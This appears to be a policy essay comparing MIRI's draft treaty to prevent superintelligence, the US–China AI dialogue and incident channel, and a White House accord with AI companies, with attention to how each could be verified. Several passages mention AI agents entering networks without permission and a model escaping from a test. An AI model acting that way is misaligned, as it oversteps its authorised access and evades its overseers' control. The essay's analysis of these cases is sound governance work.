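MIRI itself raises the main objections to its plan. The treaty would give up many benefits of better AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets. MIRI justifies these drawbacks by the danger of human extinction, and argues that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 will think the treaty gives up far too much, and inspections could not settle that disagreement.

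On intrusion, the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. This lets both governments judge compliance for themselves, but a third country would have to show its companies' records to two foreign powers. The monitoring equipment could still partly meet Daley's requirement of filterability by removing sensitive details before the technical body received the data. The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, although a cheat might then choose to work there.

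Monitoring researchers and training runs would also give governments new powers over their own citizens. MIRI answers that superintelligence would concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. This is a good reply for readers who expect someone to build a controllable superintelligence soon, but others will think that monitoring would definitely reduce freedom to prevent a danger that might not arise.

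The treaty also offers few rewards to the United States and China, its two most important members. Countries that join may buy and make AI chips under supervision, while outsiders generally may not. This gives countries that import chips a strong reason to join, but the United States already has plenty and China is building its own industry. They would mainly gain each other's restraint, which matters most to a government that fears superintelligence. MIRI wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. In November 2026 President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

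MIRI therefore suggests approaching the treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and limited information exchanges, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. Governments could take some of the early steps without sharing MIRI's view of extinction risk.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

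Two of those early steps resemble what the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. The White House and the Chinese State Council each announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which differ mainly in that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage restricts what a country may build or gives outsiders any access.

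The White House promised the next exchange by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

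Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The most specific result was the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, though VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included it.

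The leaders therefore kept to the November date to the extent that they talked about AI. It is still unclear whether officials also held a working session of the dialogue, or whether the incident channel has opened. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on Bessent's comments after the summit, mentions neither. It does report that three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent abroad. The talks went ahead anyway, probably because a warning channel requires so little of either side.

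Its usefulness will depend on details that the governments have not made public. One investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the call. Experts interviewed by VOA suggest starting with serious cases, such as an AI agent that enters another country's networks without permission or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Technical staff could handle most of these, but both leaders would need to hear quickly about an incident that affected control of nuclear weapons.

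### How much a warning would be worth

The channel's most obvious use is to stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if an AI agent entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it hadn't ordered the intrusion. A government that had ordered it could also use the channel to claim that it was an accident.

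Suppose China finds an American AI agent in a power company's network and thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington sent it deliberately. Suppose also that Washington would report every accident within a day, and would falsely report half of its deliberate attacks as accidents. The chance that the attack was deliberate, once a report arrives, is

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 18%

The report is reassuring but far from conclusive. The next two cases change one assumption at a time.

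| Situation | Chance of a deliberate attack after a report | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Washington reports every accident and disguises half its attacks | 18% | 100% |
| American companies notice only half their accidents in time | 30% | 30% |
| Better evidence lets Washington disguise only a tenth of its attacks | 4% | 100% |

In the second case China learns nothing from the channel, because an honest government is no more likely to send a report than a dishonest one. This is a realistic problem, since OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist quoted by VOA, says that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies would also need to monitor their own agents closely enough to detect such incidents.

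A government that warns the other side about an accident might also have to reveal secrets to explain it convincingly, such as what an unreleased model can do or how it escaped from a test. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. They could begin with a brief notice giving the time, the systems affected and a technical contact, and share more only if the other side had reason to doubt the explanation.

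Neither of the September statements includes a penalty for failing to report an accident. The omission matters less than it would in a ban, because a government that conceals an accident already risks having its rival treat it as an attack. The channel also can't reveal a secret training run, and it wasn't meant to. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The Shenzhen summit was a modest start toward that goal.

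### Turning a promise into a claim that someone can check

The last row of the table shows that even a warning channel benefits from some verification. Shih and colleagues, whose paper appeared five days after the summit, examine how countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that others can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

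For the channel, the promise "We will tell you about serious incidents" is too vague to check. A government could instead claim that its company had not told the agent to enter the network, and that the government had sent a warning within 72 hours of learning about the intrusion. The table gives one way to support this claim under each approach. The examples use methods described earlier and do not come from the paper.

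| Approach | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Oversight | An auditor reads the agent's instructions and the company's incident records, and interviews its security staff |
| Proof | The company has sent out a hash of its logs every day, so it can't rewrite them after the incident |
| Infrastructure | A network tap shows what the agent sent to the outside world and when |

The three kinds of evidence cover each other's weaknesses. An auditor could tell whether the instructions look innocent, but might be reading a forged log. The hash would show that nobody had changed the log since the incident, though not that it was complete. The tap could expose missing traffic, but not anybody's intentions. Even together, they would not rule out a secret order given by an official over the telephone. But they would make a false story harder to construct, and the move from 18% to 4% requires only that.

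The understanding about military decisions would be much harder to check. The Straits Times quotes Bessent as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both "major" and "involved" need a definition. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour on an AI system's advice is involved in every decision, but has only 36 seconds for each. A stricter claim might set a minimum review time, but only military records could confirm it, and neither army is likely to open those to the other. The understanding may still influence how both armies write their rules, but neither country should rely on it as evidence of what the other is doing.

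Incident reports would be a good place to practise such checks, because a mistake there would do less damage than one in a treaty that limits training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### The White House Accord

The third arrangement binds companies even less than the channel binds governments. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* quotes its central sentence as "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external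 auditor and a board committee among the measures.

The commentary's author negotiated security agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The author argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. A company that never hired an auditor could still say it believed companies should hire one.

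This objection is largely right. Outsiders could catch a company contradicting the accord, for example by campaigning against all external audits, but that would show insincerity rather than a breach. The document uses "will" only at the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. An outsider could check whether they had met, but "regularly" could mean every month or every three years.

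A firmer text could keep the same four layers. Each company could promise to appoint an external auditor by a certain date and to publish the auditor's yearly finding on whether the company had tested every new model for dangerous capabilities before using that model internally. Anyone could then check whether the company had appointed an auditor and published a finding, but the public would have to trust the auditor that the finding was true. The auditor would need access to unreleased models and enough independence to report bad news.

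The public also can't currently compare the companies' controls with the government's expectations. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies about rules for frontier models, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had not released the rules. The government could publish the general requirements and keep the test questions confidential, since a detailed list of security tests could help an attacker.

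Signing requires very little of a company and may help it argue that new laws are unnecessary. The government gets a public promise without having to persuade Congress. Both sides get these benefits whether or not the companies carry out the controls. Homeland Security News Wire adds that the accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. A company that delayed a model because of a bad audit would bear the losses alone, and a rival could skip the audit without penalty.

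Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and said it involved a lot of self-policing. The accord has some value as a statement of intent, because employees and journalists can cite it against a company that neglects its controls. Vague wording may also have been necessary to get six competitors to sign. That would only partly excuse the vagueness, because the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 were more detailed, according to the same commentary. The promised meetings are the accord's best chance of becoming useful, because they could produce standards precise enough for an auditor to apply.

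### The answers side by side

The last row of the table judges each arrangement by its own aim.

| Question | MIRI's draft treaty | US–China dialogue and channel | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the aim? | To prevent superintelligence anywhere | To share views on risk and stop accidents from looking like attacks | To encourage companies to control their own work |
| What does it limit? | Large training runs, unmonitored clusters and some research | Nothing | Nothing |
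| What would a breach show? | An unapproved run, undeclared chips or an unfamiliar training method | Silence or a false account after an incident, though the public texts define neither as a breach | Almost nothing, because the main text states a belief |
| What access do parties give? | Constant monitoring of declared sites, and up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in each country | Whatever information a government chooses to send | None that an outsider can demand |
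| What does each party gain? | Restraint by others, and supervised access to chips | Less risk of a conflict caused by an accident | Companies may avoid stricter rules; the government gets a public promise |
| What could go ahead unseen? | Small-scale research, and work on hidden chips or at lightly checked military sites | Any development, and incidents that companies fail to notice | Any development, with or without the recommended controls |
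| What follows a breach? | Extra monitoring, sanctions and finally force, but the United States and China can veto Council action | No stated penalty; the other side may assume an attack | No stated penalty; possible embarrassment |
| Does it suit its aim? | Partly: strong on declared chips, weak if the United States or China refuses an inspection | Potentially, if companies detect incidents and governments report them promptly | Only as a statement of intent, until the companies agree on precise standards |
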